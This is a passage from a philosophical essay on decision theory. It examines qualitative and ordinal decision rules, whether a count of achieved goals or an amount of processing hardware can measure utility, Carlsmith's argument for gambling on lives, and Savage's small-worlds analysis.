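The agent prefers f to g because f does better in states 1 and 3. It prefers g to h because g does better in states 1 and 2, and h to f because h does better in states 2 and 3. These preferences form a cycle, although all three acts offer the same one-in-three chance of each outcome and Savage's agent would be indifferent between them. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give a cycle of the same kind and compare it to Condorcet's paradox of voting, with the states as voters.

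The acts in a cycle need not be equally good. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) gives a cycle with six states and payoffs from −40 to 100, in which each act beats the next with probability 5/9. If we treat the payoffs as utilities, the rule prefers an act with an expected utility of about −1.1 to one with an expected utility of about 8.9.

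Fargier and Perny show that measuring likelihood in some other way leaves little room to repair the rule. They assume that a preference between two acts depends only on which act does better in each state. Given P3 and a complete ranking of the certain outcomes, they prove that the agent must then be using some version of the rule. It compares the event that f does at least as well as g with the event that g does at least as well as f, and prefers f if it considers the first more likely and g if it considers the second more likely. Dubois, Fargier and Perny, in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, also find only one possible form for the rule.

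Fargier and Perny then require strict preferences to be transitive, so an agent that prefers f to g and g to h must prefer f to h. The three acts above show why this is restrictive. If any two states together outweigh the third, the agent prefers f to g and g to h, so it must prefer f to h. But f does better than h only in state 1, so state 1 would have to outweigh the other two together, which contradicts the assumption.

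With at least three ranked outcomes, transitivity leaves only rules in which one group of states takes priority over all the others. The agent prefers f to g if f does better in every state of the group. If f does better in some of these states and g in others, it has no strict preference. An agent that considers no state more likely than another must put every state in the group, so it can prefer one act to another only if the first is never worse. If indifference must be transitive too, the states form a strict hierarchy. The agent then prefers f to g if f does better in the most plausible state, even if g does better in all the others, and uses the other states only to break ties.

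Dubois, Fargier and Prade reach a similar result for rules that keep most of Savage's postulates, including P2, but allow indifference to be intransitive. They apply such a rule to Savage's omelette. If the cook thinks the sixth egg is more likely good than rotten, he breaks it into the bowl. If he thinks it more likely rotten, he throws it away. If he has no opinion, all three acts are equally acceptable. He never has a reason to prefer the saucer, although it is the second-best act in both states and the obvious choice for anyone in serious doubt. Dubois and colleagues remark that this cook will often go hungry and will throw away many good eggs.

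### A pessimistic rule and its shared scale

A more cautious alternative is pessimistic qualitative utility, which Dubois and Prade proposed in 1995. Every state s has a plausibility π(s) between 0 and 1, with 1 for a state that would be no surprise at all. Every consequence has a utility u between 0 and 1. The value of an act f is

v(f) = the minimum over all states s of max(1 − π(s), u(f(s))).

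For each state, the agent takes the larger of two numbers, the state's implausibility and the utility of the act's consequence there. The value of the act is the smallest number obtained this way. So a bad consequence lowers the value of an act only if it occurs in a sufficiently plausible state. If every state is fully plausible, the formula reduces to maximin. In the omelette example, the saucer has the highest value when the cook knows little about the egg.

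The formula uses only maxima and minima, but it requires more than an order of states and an order of consequences, because it compares the implausibility of a state with the utility of a consequence. Fargier and Perny demonstrate the problem with two states, whose plausibilities are 1 and 0.5. A bold act gives the best of four outcomes in the first state and the worst in the second. A steady act gives the second-best outcome in the first state and the third-best in the second.

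| Utilities, best to worst | Value of the bold act | Value of the steady act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

On the first coding, the implausibility of the second state (0.5) is larger than all the utilities, so the agent ignores what happens there and takes the bold act. On the second coding, that implausibility is smaller than all the utilities, so the agent considers the bad outcome there and takes the steady act. Both codings rank the outcomes in the same order. The rule's answer stays the same only if we recode plausibility and utility together, on one shared scale.

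Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, argue that Savage's framework already contains a common scale for outcomes and events. Consider two acts, one that gives the best outcome if event A happens and the worst otherwise, and one that gives an intermediate outcome for certain. The agent ranks all acts, so its ranking of these two shows whether the intermediate outcome is above or below A on the scale.

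This is a fair answer, but the comparison it relies on is a standard gamble, with an event in place of a stated probability. Such comparisons reveal more than the agent's order of outcomes. If the events could be divided finely enough and the agent's other preferences satisfied Savage's postulates, the comparisons would also determine its cardinal utilities. Qualitative utility can work with only a few coarse levels, which is useful when the agent's judgments are no finer than that.

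This coarseness leads to some odd choices. Dubois and colleagues describe a lottery whose prize changes from a seaside trip to a less attractive mountain trip. An agent that uses their qualitative utility either doesn't mind the change, because it never thought winning very plausible, or values the new ticket as highly as the mountain trip itself, because it treats winning as settled. An expected-utility maximiser would mind the change and would prefer the mountain trip to the ticket. The general form of their rule can also violate P2, because a consequence that two acts share may affect which of them the agent prefers.

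### Does ignorance of distances favour the worst case?

If we know only the order of the outcomes, we can't take averages, but it doesn't follow that we should use maximin, which chooses the act with the best worst case. Maximax, which chooses the act with the best best case, also uses only the order. In the opening example, maximin picks the sure middle outcome on all three codings, while maximax picks the coin toss on all three. If we also know the probabilities, we can compare acts by any quantile between the worst and best cases. Preferring maximin to these other rules requires a premise in favour of caution, which doesn't follow from not knowing the distances between outcomes.

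Maximin isn't neutral about the distances between outcomes either. An agent that uses it would choose the middle outcome for certain over a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of the best outcome and a one-in-a-million chance of the worst. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, an expected-utility maximiser would do this only if the middle outcome had a utility of at least 0.999999. So an agent that adopts maximin because it doesn't know where the middle outcome lies chooses as if it knew that the middle outcome was almost as good as the best.

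Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* shows that a version of maximin is a form of expected-utility maximisation if differences in utility can be infinitely large and the agent ignores differences that are infinitely small by comparison. The agent must also care infinitely more about each step down the ranking than about the steps above it. If two gambles have the same worst outcome, this agent prefers the one in which that outcome is less likely. Some agents may have preferences like these, but we can't infer them from a ranking alone.

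### Asking for the missing information

Han (2014), in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, defends using only the order of payoffs. Han objects that expected utility's verdicts change when we stretch or squeeze the scale, and looks for a rule whose verdicts do not. Han starts with stochastic dominance, then considers ways to decide the cases it leaves open. A majority vote between the two probability distributions produces cycles. The median avoids them, but Han rejects it as arbitrary, since 0.618 would do as well as one half. Han finally offers two tie-breaks. An optimist compares the chances of doing better than some threshold, and a pessimist compares the risks of doing worse. But the choice between optimism and pessimism seems just as arbitrary as the choice of a quantile, and it can completely determine the decision in the cases that dominance leaves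 open.

One reply to Han is that we can usually ask the agent about a gamble, and the answer doesn't have to be precise. Suppose the agent would not trade the middle outcome for a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, but would if the chances were 60% and 40%. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the middle outcome's utility is between 0.3 and 0.6. Dominance can't settle any choice between the middle outcome and such a gamble, but these bounds settle all of them except those where the chance of the best outcome is between 30% and 60%.

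Han could object that the standard gamble assumes expected utility, which is what's in dispute. But the answers can also be evidence against expected utility. An agent that maximises the median will give up any intermediate outcome for the gamble once the chance of the best outcome passes one half, however good or bad the intermediate outcome is. An agent that maximises the 0.1 quantile always switches at 90%. If an agent demands a 95% chance before it gives up its second-best outcome, but only a 10% chance before it gives up its second-worst, then it cares about more than the order. I expect most people to answer this way.

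Sometimes no probability makes the agent indifferent. Lehmann imagines a patient who will die within weeks without an operation that would bring either a long and happy life or immediate death. The patient might want the operation however small its chance of success, and Lehmann argues that this need not be irrational, although it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's postulates. The standard gamble then gives no ordinary utility for the few remaining weeks. But we have learned much more than how the patient ranks the outcomes, because we know which option to choose at every chance of success.

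The reply is weakest when there is no single agent to ask. An official who sets one policy for thousands of people may know that they all prefer a larger payoff to a smaller one, but have no practical way to learn anything else about their preferences. Rostek's quantiles are then a reasonable option, though the official still has to decide which quantile to use.

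## When does a count of achieved goals measure utility?

A count of achieved goals has a natural unit, unlike a ranking of careers or letter grades, so averaging counts seems less arbitrary than averaging ranks. But the average count is a good guide to choice only if each further goal adds the same amount of utility, whichever goal it is and whatever the agent has already achieved.

### What a count leaves out

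A count of achieved goals doesn't reflect how much each goal matters. Suppose a woman has two goals for the week, to sign the lease on a flat and to return a library book. Each adds one to her count, although she would give up the second to secure the first. The count also depends on how she writes her list. If she replaces "sign the lease" with "read the lease" and "sign it", getting the flat adds two to her count instead of one.

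A count also ignores how close the agent came to a goal it missed, and how far it exceeded a goal it met. A charity that raises £9,900 towards a goal of £10,000 scores the same as a charity that raises nothing. Yan, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis*, reuse data on three machines for testing integrated circuits. The decision analysts Keeney and Lilien had worked out how a leading customer valued the machines on 17 attributes, and Bordley and Kirkwood later set a target for each attribute. The OR 9000 and the J941 meet the same number of targets. But the customer's value function, which reflects how well a machine does on each attribute, scores the OR 9000 at 0.133 and the J941 at −0.180. For instance, the OR 9000 needs only half the delivery time that the target allows, while the J941 needs all of it. Weighting the targets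 by importance doesn't help, because it puts the J941 ahead.

Goals can also affect each other's value. Two goals are substitutes if achieving one makes the other less valuable, as with two job offers. They are complements if achieving one makes the other more valuable, as with a visa and a plane ticket. A single list of goals can contain both. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) describes a buyer who finds a house worthwhile if its price is reasonable, or if it has both a satisfactory location and adequate facilities. A house that meets only the price goal has the same count as one that meets only the location goal, but only the first is worthwhile.

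An agent with ten all-or-nothing goals can end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of achieved goals. Yan and colleagues point out that, in general, its utility needs a separate number for each set. If achieving nothing is worth 0 and achieving everything is worth 1, that leaves 1,022 numbers to find. Measuring utility by the count determines all of them and gives the same number to all 252 sets of five goals.

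### The exact conditions

Suppose from now on that every goal is all-or-nothing and the agent maximises expected utility. The count of achieved goals is then a utility exactly when two conditions hold.

1. Additive independence: the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each goal the same probability of success.
2. Equal weight: the agent is indifferent between achieving any one goal alone and achieving any other alone, and prefers either to achieving nothing.

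The first condition comes from Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). Fishburn considered consequences with several parts and proved that, under a condition of this kind, the utility of a consequence is a sum of functions, one for each part. The parts can be anything, so the result covers goals that the agent either achieves or doesn't.

For all-or-nothing goals the proof is short. Take any set of k goals, and let achieving nothing have a utility of 0. One lottery achieves the whole set with probability 1/k and otherwise achieves nothing. Another picks one of the k goals at random and achieves only that one. Each goal in the set has a probability of 1/k in both lotteries, so by additive independence the agent is indifferent between them:

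(1/k) × u(whole set) = (1/k) × [u(goal 1 alone) + … + u(goal k alone)].

Multiplying both sides by k shows that the utility of the set is the sum of the utilities of its members. If each goal alone has utility w, the set has utility k × w, which is the count in different units.

The conditions are also necessary. An agent whose utility is the count ranks acts only by the expected number of goals achieved, which is the sum of the goals' separate probabilities. In the four-or-ten choice, the coin toss gives each of ten goals a probability of 1/2, for a total of 5, while the sure act gives four goals a probability of 1, for a total of 4.

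Additive independence is a strong requirement because it makes the agent ignore whether its goals succeed together or separately. A charity that wants to vaccinate two villages would have to be indifferent between a coin toss that decides whether both villages or neither get the vaccine and a coin toss that decides which one of them gets it. If the disease can spread from one village to the other, the charity has good reason to care about the difference.

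### A test with two goals

We can use a choice between two acts to test whether a count of achieved goals measures an agent's utility. Suppose the agent has two equally important goals and can either achieve exactly one for certain or toss a fair coin to achieve both or neither. Each act achieves one goal on average, so an agent whose utility is the count is indifferent between them.

To see what a preference either way would mean, we can use the multiplicative utility function of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) explain in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*. For two all-or-nothing goals it is

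u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + k·k₁·k₂·x₁·x₂.

Here x₁ is 1 if the agent achieves the first goal and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ does the same for the second goal. The numbers k₁ and k₂ are the utilities of each goal alone. Since both goals together have a utility of 1, the remaining constant must be

k = [1 − (k₁ + k₂)] / (k₁·k₂).

It is negative for substitutes, positive for complements and zero if the goals don't interact.

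| Utility of one goal alone | k | Expected utility, sure one | Expected utility, both or neither | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Sure one |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Coin toss |

In the first row, the second goal adds only 0.4 to the 0.6 from the first, so the agent prefers the guarantee. In the last row, the second goal adds 0.6, so the agent prefers the gamble. The first agent would gamble only if the chance of achieving both goals were above 60%, while the last would gamble if it were above 40%.

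*Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares some preferences over targets to series and parallel failure in reliability theory, which are the two extreme cases here. A machine with two parts in parallel works as long as either part works. If goals combine this way, one goal alone is worth 1, as much as both, and the agent has no reason to gamble. A machine with its parts in series needs both. If goals combine that way, one goal alone is worth 0, so a guarantee of one goal is useless.

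The test can mislead us if the goals are not equally important. Suppose the first goal alone is worth 0.8 and the second 0.2. These add up to 1, the value of achieving both, so the goals do not interact. But the agent prefers the first goal for certain to the coin toss, and the coin toss to the second goal for certain. We can fix this by using another fair coin to decide which goal the guarantee delivers. Each goal then has a 50% chance under both acts, and the agent is indifferent, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. We can separately test whether the goals have equal weight by asking the agent to choose between them.

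With more than two goals, the multiplicative form requires mutual utility independence, which means that the agent's preferences among gambles on some of the goals never depend on which of the others it is certain to achieve. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that, under this assumption, utility is additive across the whole list if the agent is indifferent in one test of this kind on one pair of goals. The assumption is also fairly easy to check. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that it is enough to check as many conditions as there are attributes, each involving either a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one.

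The house buyer fails this check, because the location makes no difference to him once the price is reasonable. No single value of k can describe his preferences, because location and facilities are complements, while a good price is a substitute for the two together.

For equally important goals, the multiplicative form makes each further goal worth a fixed multiple r of the one before. The utility of four goals out of ten is then (1 − r⁴)/(1 − r¹⁰), or 0.4 if r is exactly 1. If each goal is worth 10% less than the last, the utility of four goals is about 0.53, so the agent should take the sure four. If each is worth 10% more, the utility is about 0.29, so the agent should toss the coin. The two acts are about equally good if each goal is worth 8% less than the last. An agent could easily overlook an 8% difference when comparing two goals, but it is enough to cancel the coin toss's average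 advantage of one goal.

### Counting towards an uncertain requirement

Sometimes we can work out the utility of a count from what the goals are for. Suppose a research team has ten goals, and its funder will renew the grant if the team achieves enough of them but will not say how many are enough. If the team cares only about the grant, the utility of n goals is the probability that n meets the requirement:

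u(n) = P(requirement ≤ n).

The nth goal adds to utility the probability that the funder requires exactly n goals. Utility therefore rises by the same amount with each goal only if every number from one to ten is equally likely to be the requirement. In that case, the sure four has a 40% chance of securing the grant and the coin toss has a 50% chance. If there is a 60% chance that the funder requires four goals or fewer, the team should take the sure four. If the funder will certainly require all ten, achieving four has no utility.

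We can describe any expected-utility maximiser this way, whether or not it has a funder. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) notes that a bounded, increasing utility, scaled to run from 0 to 1, has the same mathematical form as a cumulative probability. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that its outcome is at least as good as an uncertain benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi show that Savage's postulates fit this description too, so an observer cannot tell whether the agent is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. A concave utility corresponds to a target that is more likely to be low than high. The most likely target for Bernoulli's prisoner, who needs more money to buy his freedom, is the ransom.

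An agent can be ignorant of the requirement in more than one way, and treating every number as equally likely is only one of them. Castagnoli and Li Calzi find that if an agent's beliefs about the requirement are neutral about its location, the agent's utility must be linear or exponential. If the beliefs are neutral about scale instead, the utility must be a power function or a logarithm. The multiplicative curves for equal goals are exponential, and the square root is a power function, so ignorance of the requirement is no reason to prefer the plain count to either of these.

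This method also assumes that the requirement is independent of how many goals the agent achieves. Suppose the funder requires three goals in a lean year and six in a good year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. One plan achieves three goals in a lean year and six in a good year, while another does the reverse. Both plans have an even chance of three goals or six, so they have the same expected utility under any utility function that depends only on the count. But the first plan always secures the grant, while the second secures it only in lean years. Bordley and LiCalzi recommend setting a separate target for each state in such cases.

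The requirement describes many agents only figuratively. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of their benchmark and admit that they find none fully convincing. The equivalence also weakens when it matters which goals the agent achieves as well as how many. According to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, we cannot always express a utility over several attributes in terms of targets.

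### Where a count is close enough

Savage accepted that people can seldom write down their utilities accurately, but he thought that in some problems a straightforward commodity is so nearly proportional to utility that we can use it instead. His examples were money, lives, man-hours, hospital bed days and submarines sighted.

Each of these is an amount of something whose units are much alike. One bed day is usually about as useful as another, which takes care of equal weight. And a typical problem involves only a small part of the total, so one unit hardly affects the value of the next. An agent's ten goals may be alike in neither respect. (Hardware comes in like units, but an agent usually values it for what it can do with it, which raises separate problems.)

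Savage credits another case to von Neumann. If a problem has exactly two consequences, such as the overall success or failure of a venture, we can set the utility of success to 1 and of failure to 0. The agent should then choose the act with the highest probability of success, and we don't need to measure any other utilities. This covers an agent with one all-or-nothing goal. It would also cover an agent with ten goals if every available act achieved either all of them or none. But a guaranteed four goals is a third consequence. We could count it as a failure, with a utility of 0, or as a success, with the same utility as all ten goals, but von Neumann's method gives us no reason to assign it 0.4.

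Savage also remarked that the law of large numbers often lets us treat cash as proportional to utility when observations cost little. A similar argument works for large numbers of small goals that succeed or fail independently. If an agent pursues 10,000 such goals, each with an even chance of success, it will almost certainly achieve between 4,800 and 5,200. An agent that can be this sure of its total under every available plan should choose the plan with the highest expected count, almost regardless of how its utility curves, unless two plans have very close expected counts. The argument fails for the four-or-ten choice because all ten goals depend on one coin toss.

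### One life for certain, or a 1% chance of a thousand

Lives, which are on Savage's list, make the best case for using the count even in a single high-stakes gamble. In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten lives on average but will probably save nobody. Carlsmith thinks we should take it even if we face the choice only once, and gives three arguments.

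The first argument breaks the gamble into steps. Suppose we are always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a fair coin to save twice as many or nobody. Then saving one person is as good as a 50% chance of saving two, which is as good as a 25% chance of saving four, and so on. After seven tosses we reach a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people, which is clearly worse than a 1% chance of saving a thousand.

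This argument will not persuade someone whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. They demand four times as many lives at each toss, or 16,384 after seven tosses, so they refuse the gamble. Carlsmith allows for people who demand more than double, as long as they do not demand too much. With seven tosses, the argument works for anyone who never demands more than about 2.7 times as many lives at each toss.

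His second argument makes no assumption about rates of exchange. An urn holds a hundred numbered balls, and we save all thousand people if we draw ball 1. Saving Bob, one of the thousand, on ball 2 instead would be no better or worse, since the two balls are equally likely. So we move Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3, and so on, until we save ten people whichever ball we draw, which is better than saving one.

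Each move in this argument applies additive independence. It leaves every person's chance of survival unchanged and alters only who survives together with whom. That change can matter, though it usually seems not to. If the two people in danger are the parents of a small child, the child would be better off with one parent for certain than with an even chance of both or neither. Carlsmith describes saving lives as an easy case for expected utility, because the value of each life is plausibly independent of what happens to the others.

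For the third argument, Carlsmith supposes that a thousand people are drowning and that the safe option would save one of them at random. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of survival under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all thousand would want us to gamble.

They would no longer all agree if we knew whom the safe option would save, because that person would lose a guaranteed rescue. Some philosophers think we owe more to an identified person than to a statistical one. Carlsmith replies that everyone should then be willing to pay to keep us from finding out who it is, which seems absurd. The reply is weaker if the safe option could only ever have saved one particular person, such as the one nearest the shore. But the urn argument still applies, as long as that person's life has the same weight as anyone else's.

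A more serious worry is that these arguments seem to have no stopping point. If we always accept the coin toss for twice as many lives, then for any probability, however small, there is some number of lives for which we should give up a certain rescue. Carlsmith calls this a red flag and suspects that the answer involves a bounded utility function. Savage's postulates require utility to be bounded, so an agent that satisfies them cannot count lives at full value without limit. A fixed population sets a very high limit. With eight billion people at risk, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all would still be better than saving seven for certain. If utility levels off before that limit, the urn argument must fail for some number of people, although none of its steps depends on how many there are.

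### Equally good goals and risky choices

Someone could agree that every life is equally valuable and that saving a thousand is a thousand times as good as saving one, yet still refuse Carlsmith's gamble. We need another premise to get from those claims to a rule for risky choices. The philosopher John Broome calls this premise Bernoulli's hypothesis in *Weighing Goods* (1991). It holds that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives that person at least as much expected good.

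An agent that rejects this hypothesis could think that two goals are twice as good as one and still have a utility equal to the square root of the goodness. In the two-goal test, it would assign a utility of 0.71 to one goal and 0.5 to the coin toss, so it would take the guarantee. An agent for whom the goals are substitutes would also take the guarantee, so we cannot tell the two agents apart by this test.

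Broome was inclined to accept the hypothesis. He suggested that we may have no notion of amounts of good apart from how we weigh them against each other under uncertainty. If he is right, an agent that consistently takes the sure goal does not think that two goals are twice as good as one, even if it says it does. But people also weigh goods when nothing is uncertain, such as when they divide benefits between friends. If those judgments also measure amounts of good, the two measures could differ.

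Economists have had a similar dispute about utilitarianism. In 1955 John Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who ranks social outcomes. He assumed that the observer and every member of society maximise expected utility, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever all the members are. He proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and he took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent preferences among lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. If each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, the observer is adding up square roots of well-being. John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The square of a non-negative expected utility represents the same preferences, and nothing in Harsanyi's assumptions makes the unsquared version the true measure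 of well-being.

Part of this objection disappears when we count lives. If each person cares only about whether she survives, her utility takes only two values, as in von Neumann's case, so there is no dispute about the shape of her utility function. Harsanyi's assumption about the observer then amounts to additive independence, because everyone is indifferent between two options that give each person the same chance of survival. His theorem does not determine the weights, so we need a separate moral premise that all lives count equally.

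Given that premise, risk aversion about the total number of lives saved is hard to defend. An observer whose utility is the square root of that number values saving one person for certain at 1 and a 1% chance of saving a thousand at about 0.32. This observer would therefore save one of a thousand drowning people at random, even though the gamble would give each of them ten times the chance of survival.

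An agent with ten goals of its own wrongs nobody by taking the sure four, so this argument gives it no reason to toss the coin. (Whether an agent may be cautious even about correctly measured utility is a separate question.) It would be different if the goals were promises to ten people who each cared only about their own. If the agent chose the four promises at random, each person's promise would have a 40% chance of being kept under the guarantee and a 50% chance under the coin toss, so all ten would want the agent to toss the coin.

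## When does an amount of hardware measure utility?

Processors are much alike, so a count of them doesn't mix important items with trivial ones, as a list of goals can. But most agents want processors only for the work they do, so the utility of having ten depends on the best use the agent can find for them. The same is true of memory and money. The first theory of utility concerned money, and much of it applies to hardware with little change.

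### Bernoulli's ducats and Cramer's limit

Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* appeared in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954. To calculate how the worth of a gamble depends on its owner's wealth, Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. If x is the person's wealth, then

du = b × dx/x, and so u(x) = b × log x + a constant,

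where b is any positive number. Someone who owns w ducats besides Bernoulli's lottery ticket, with its even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, should then value the ticket at √(w × (w + 20,000)) − w. This comes to about 1,318 ducats for a person with 100 ducats and about 9,545 for a person with 100,000. The owner should accept an offer of 9,000 if he has less than 40,500 ducats and refuse it if he has more.

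Bernoulli counted earning power as part of wealth. A beggar who makes ten ducats a year would refuse an offer of fifty to give up begging, because he would starve once he had spent them. If he would accept no less than a hundred, Bernoulli counts his wealth as a hundred ducats, although he owns nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent's stock of hardware should include any machines it can borrow.

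Logarithmic utility explains why people buy insurance even though it lowers their expected wealth. A Petersburg merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, and his expected loss without it is 500. He should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 should be willing to sell at that price. Splitting a cargo between ships also raises expected utility. If a man has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 in goods abroad, and one ship in ten sinks, the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him on one ship and 7,033 on two, although their expected value is 7,200 either way.

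Bernoulli's inquiry began with a problem from his cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling with each further toss. The nth toss adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2 ducat to Paul's expected winnings. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet Nicolas thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell Paul's place for twenty ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game (now called the St Petersburg gamble) is worth two ducats to a man who owns nothing, about four to a man with a hundred, and about six to a man with a thousand.

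The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had found a similar solution in 1728. He wrote that having more than ten or twenty million ducats would give him no more pleasure than having that amount. If we treat every prize above 2²⁴ ducats, roughly 16.8 million, as worth exactly 2²⁴, the game is worth 13 ducats. Cramer also tried using the square root of the winnings as their utility, which lowers the game's value to 2.9 ducats.

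Cramer's upper limit on utility is more robust than his square root. If Peter pays 4ⁿ ducats instead, the expected square root is infinite again, and Savage pointed out that the prizes can be adjusted to make the expected logarithm infinite too. No choice of prizes can make the expected value of a bounded utility infinite. Savage agreed with Cramer about the upper limit and thought there was a good argument for a lower one as well, since we all accept slight risks to our total wealth every day to avoid more moderate losses.

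### Four processors for certain, or a coin toss for ten

For hardware, the limit can come from the task. Suppose an agent has no processors and a job that would take one processor 20 hours. Nine tenths of the job can run in parallel, split among any number of processors, while the remaining tenth must run on one processor, step by step. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed with N processors, relative to one:

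speed = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/N).

However many processors the agent gets, the job can't run ten times as fast, because the serial tenth takes two hours regardless.

The agent can have four processors for certain, or toss a fair coin for ten or none. Four processors run the job at 3.08 times the speed of one, and ten run it at 5.26 times.

| What the agent averages | Sure four | Coin toss | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
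| Number of processors | 4 | 5 | Coin toss |
| Speed on the parallel job | 3.08 | 2.63 | Sure four |
| Success at a task that needs eight processors | 0 | 0.5 | Coin toss |

The first four processors add more speed than the next six, so an agent that wants speed should take the sure four. But if more than 20/21 of the job, or about 95%, can run in parallel, the coin toss has the higher expected speed. The last row is for a task that can't run on fewer than eight processors. Four are then no better than none, so the agent should gamble. Memory often works this way, since a program that needs 64 gigabytes may not start on 40.

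The choice also depends on how many processors the agent already owns. With the sure four, an agent that owns eleven would run the parallel job at 6.25 times the speed of a single processor. The coin toss would leave it at 5.5 or 7 times that speed, which also averages 6.25, so an agent that owns more than eleven should toss the coin. If the agent's utility is instead the logarithm of its total number of processors, it should toss the coin when it owns more than eight. For such an agent, the coin toss is as good as 4.88 certain processors if it owns a hundred, and 4.99 if it owns a thousand. The expected count, five, is therefore nearly the right measure for a large owner. This fits Savage's tangent approximation, which treats a smooth utility as almost a straight line over a small enough range. The idea goes back to Bernoulli, who allowed that expected winnings were a fair guide when the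 stakes were insignificant.

But the approximation requires a smooth utility curve, and in the eight-processor task, utility jumps at the eighth processor. An agent that owns seven processors should take the guaranteed four, because then it can certainly run the task, while the coin toss gives it only an even chance.

Speed may also fail to measure utility. With no other hardware, the agent would finish the 20-hour job in 6.5 hours with four processors and in 3.8 hours with ten. If the results are due in eight hours, four processors are as good as ten. If they are due in five, four are useless. If every hour of delay costs the same, the agent should compare expected finishing times, which favour the sure four whenever it owns fewer than twenty processors. An agent with fifteen would therefore get the higher average speed from the coin toss and the shorter average wait from the sure four.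 (The differences are tiny, about 0.2% in speed and under a minute in time.)

Averaging the number of processors makes the most sense for an agent that can freely sell those it doesn't need and buy any it lacks. Ten processors are then worth whatever ten cost. If the agent is also rich, its utility is nearly linear over that amount of money, so it should toss the coin. But prices change, and a shortage may leave no processors to buy.

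### When the prize is only an opportunity

Savage discussed this kind of uncertainty in his section on small worlds, the simplified decisions that people face. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Each option is an act whose consequences depend on later events, in what Savage called the grand world, even though Jones seems to be choosing among three certain pleasures. The convertible is worth more if he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, the money is worth more if someone in his family falls ill, and either car is good to own if prices are about to rise.

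Savage asked what we would learn about Jones by applying the seven postulates to the small world. Suppose that prize h is better than prize g, and Jones gets h if event B happens and g if it doesn't. The true expected utility of this bet is

E(g) + P(B) × E(h − g | B),

where E(g) is the expected utility of having g, and E(h − g | B) is the average advantage of h over g if B happens. Now define

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

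The expected utility of the bet is then E(g) + Q(B) × [E(h) − E(g)]. An observer would expect the same formula from someone who gives B a probability of Q(B), so Jones ranks his bets by Q. If the small world satisfies the postulates, Q is the same for every pair of prizes, and it is the only probability that fits his rankings. But Q equals P only if the advantage of one prize over another is the same, on average, whether or not B happens.

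For example, a company might think next week is equally likely to be busy or quiet. An extra processor would be worth 3 to it in a busy week and 1 in a quiet week, and each further processor would add the same again. A guaranteed processor has an expected utility of 2. A processor that arrives only if the week is busy is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and one that arrives only if the week is quiet is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The company would be indifferent between the busy-week processor and a spinner with a 75% chance of delivering a processor, since 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If we assumed that a processor was worth the same in either week, we would conclude that the company thought a busy week three times as likely as a quiet one.

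Savage proved that for any act in such a small world, the expected utility is the sum of E(k) × Q(k) over its prizes k, where Q(k) is the apparent probability of getting k. The utility that an observer finds for a prize is therefore its true expected utility in the grand world. In our example, two processors for certain are worth 4, and the observer correctly finds them twice as good as one. Savage called this result "somewhat surprising".

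We can sometimes detect the distortion. Suppose that a second processor would double the value in a busy week but add nothing in a quiet one. The apparent probability of a busy week would still be 3/4 if we inferred it from bets with one processor as the prize, but 6/7 if the prize was two. With one processor as the prize, the company would rather bet on a spinner with an 80% chance of winning than on a busy week. With two, it would rather bet on a busy week, and this reversal violates P4. The error stays hidden only if the prizes keep the same relative values in every state.

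Savage thought that such a hidden error was unlikely, but he couldn't find a practical test to exclude it and called this a ground for caution. He was confident about lotteries in which someone draws a numbered ticket from a drum, because the number drawn has no effect on what a car or $1,000 is worth. The coin in the four-or-ten choice is harmless for the same reason. But when hardware is the prize, bets on the demand for computing, the price of electricity or the release of a faster chip are not harmless, because their outcomes can change what the hardware is worth.

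### Beliefs that choices cannot reveal

Savage's derivation compares the small world with a grand world in which the probabilities are already known. Without that knowledge, we can't say which description of the company is correct. These three predict the same choices:

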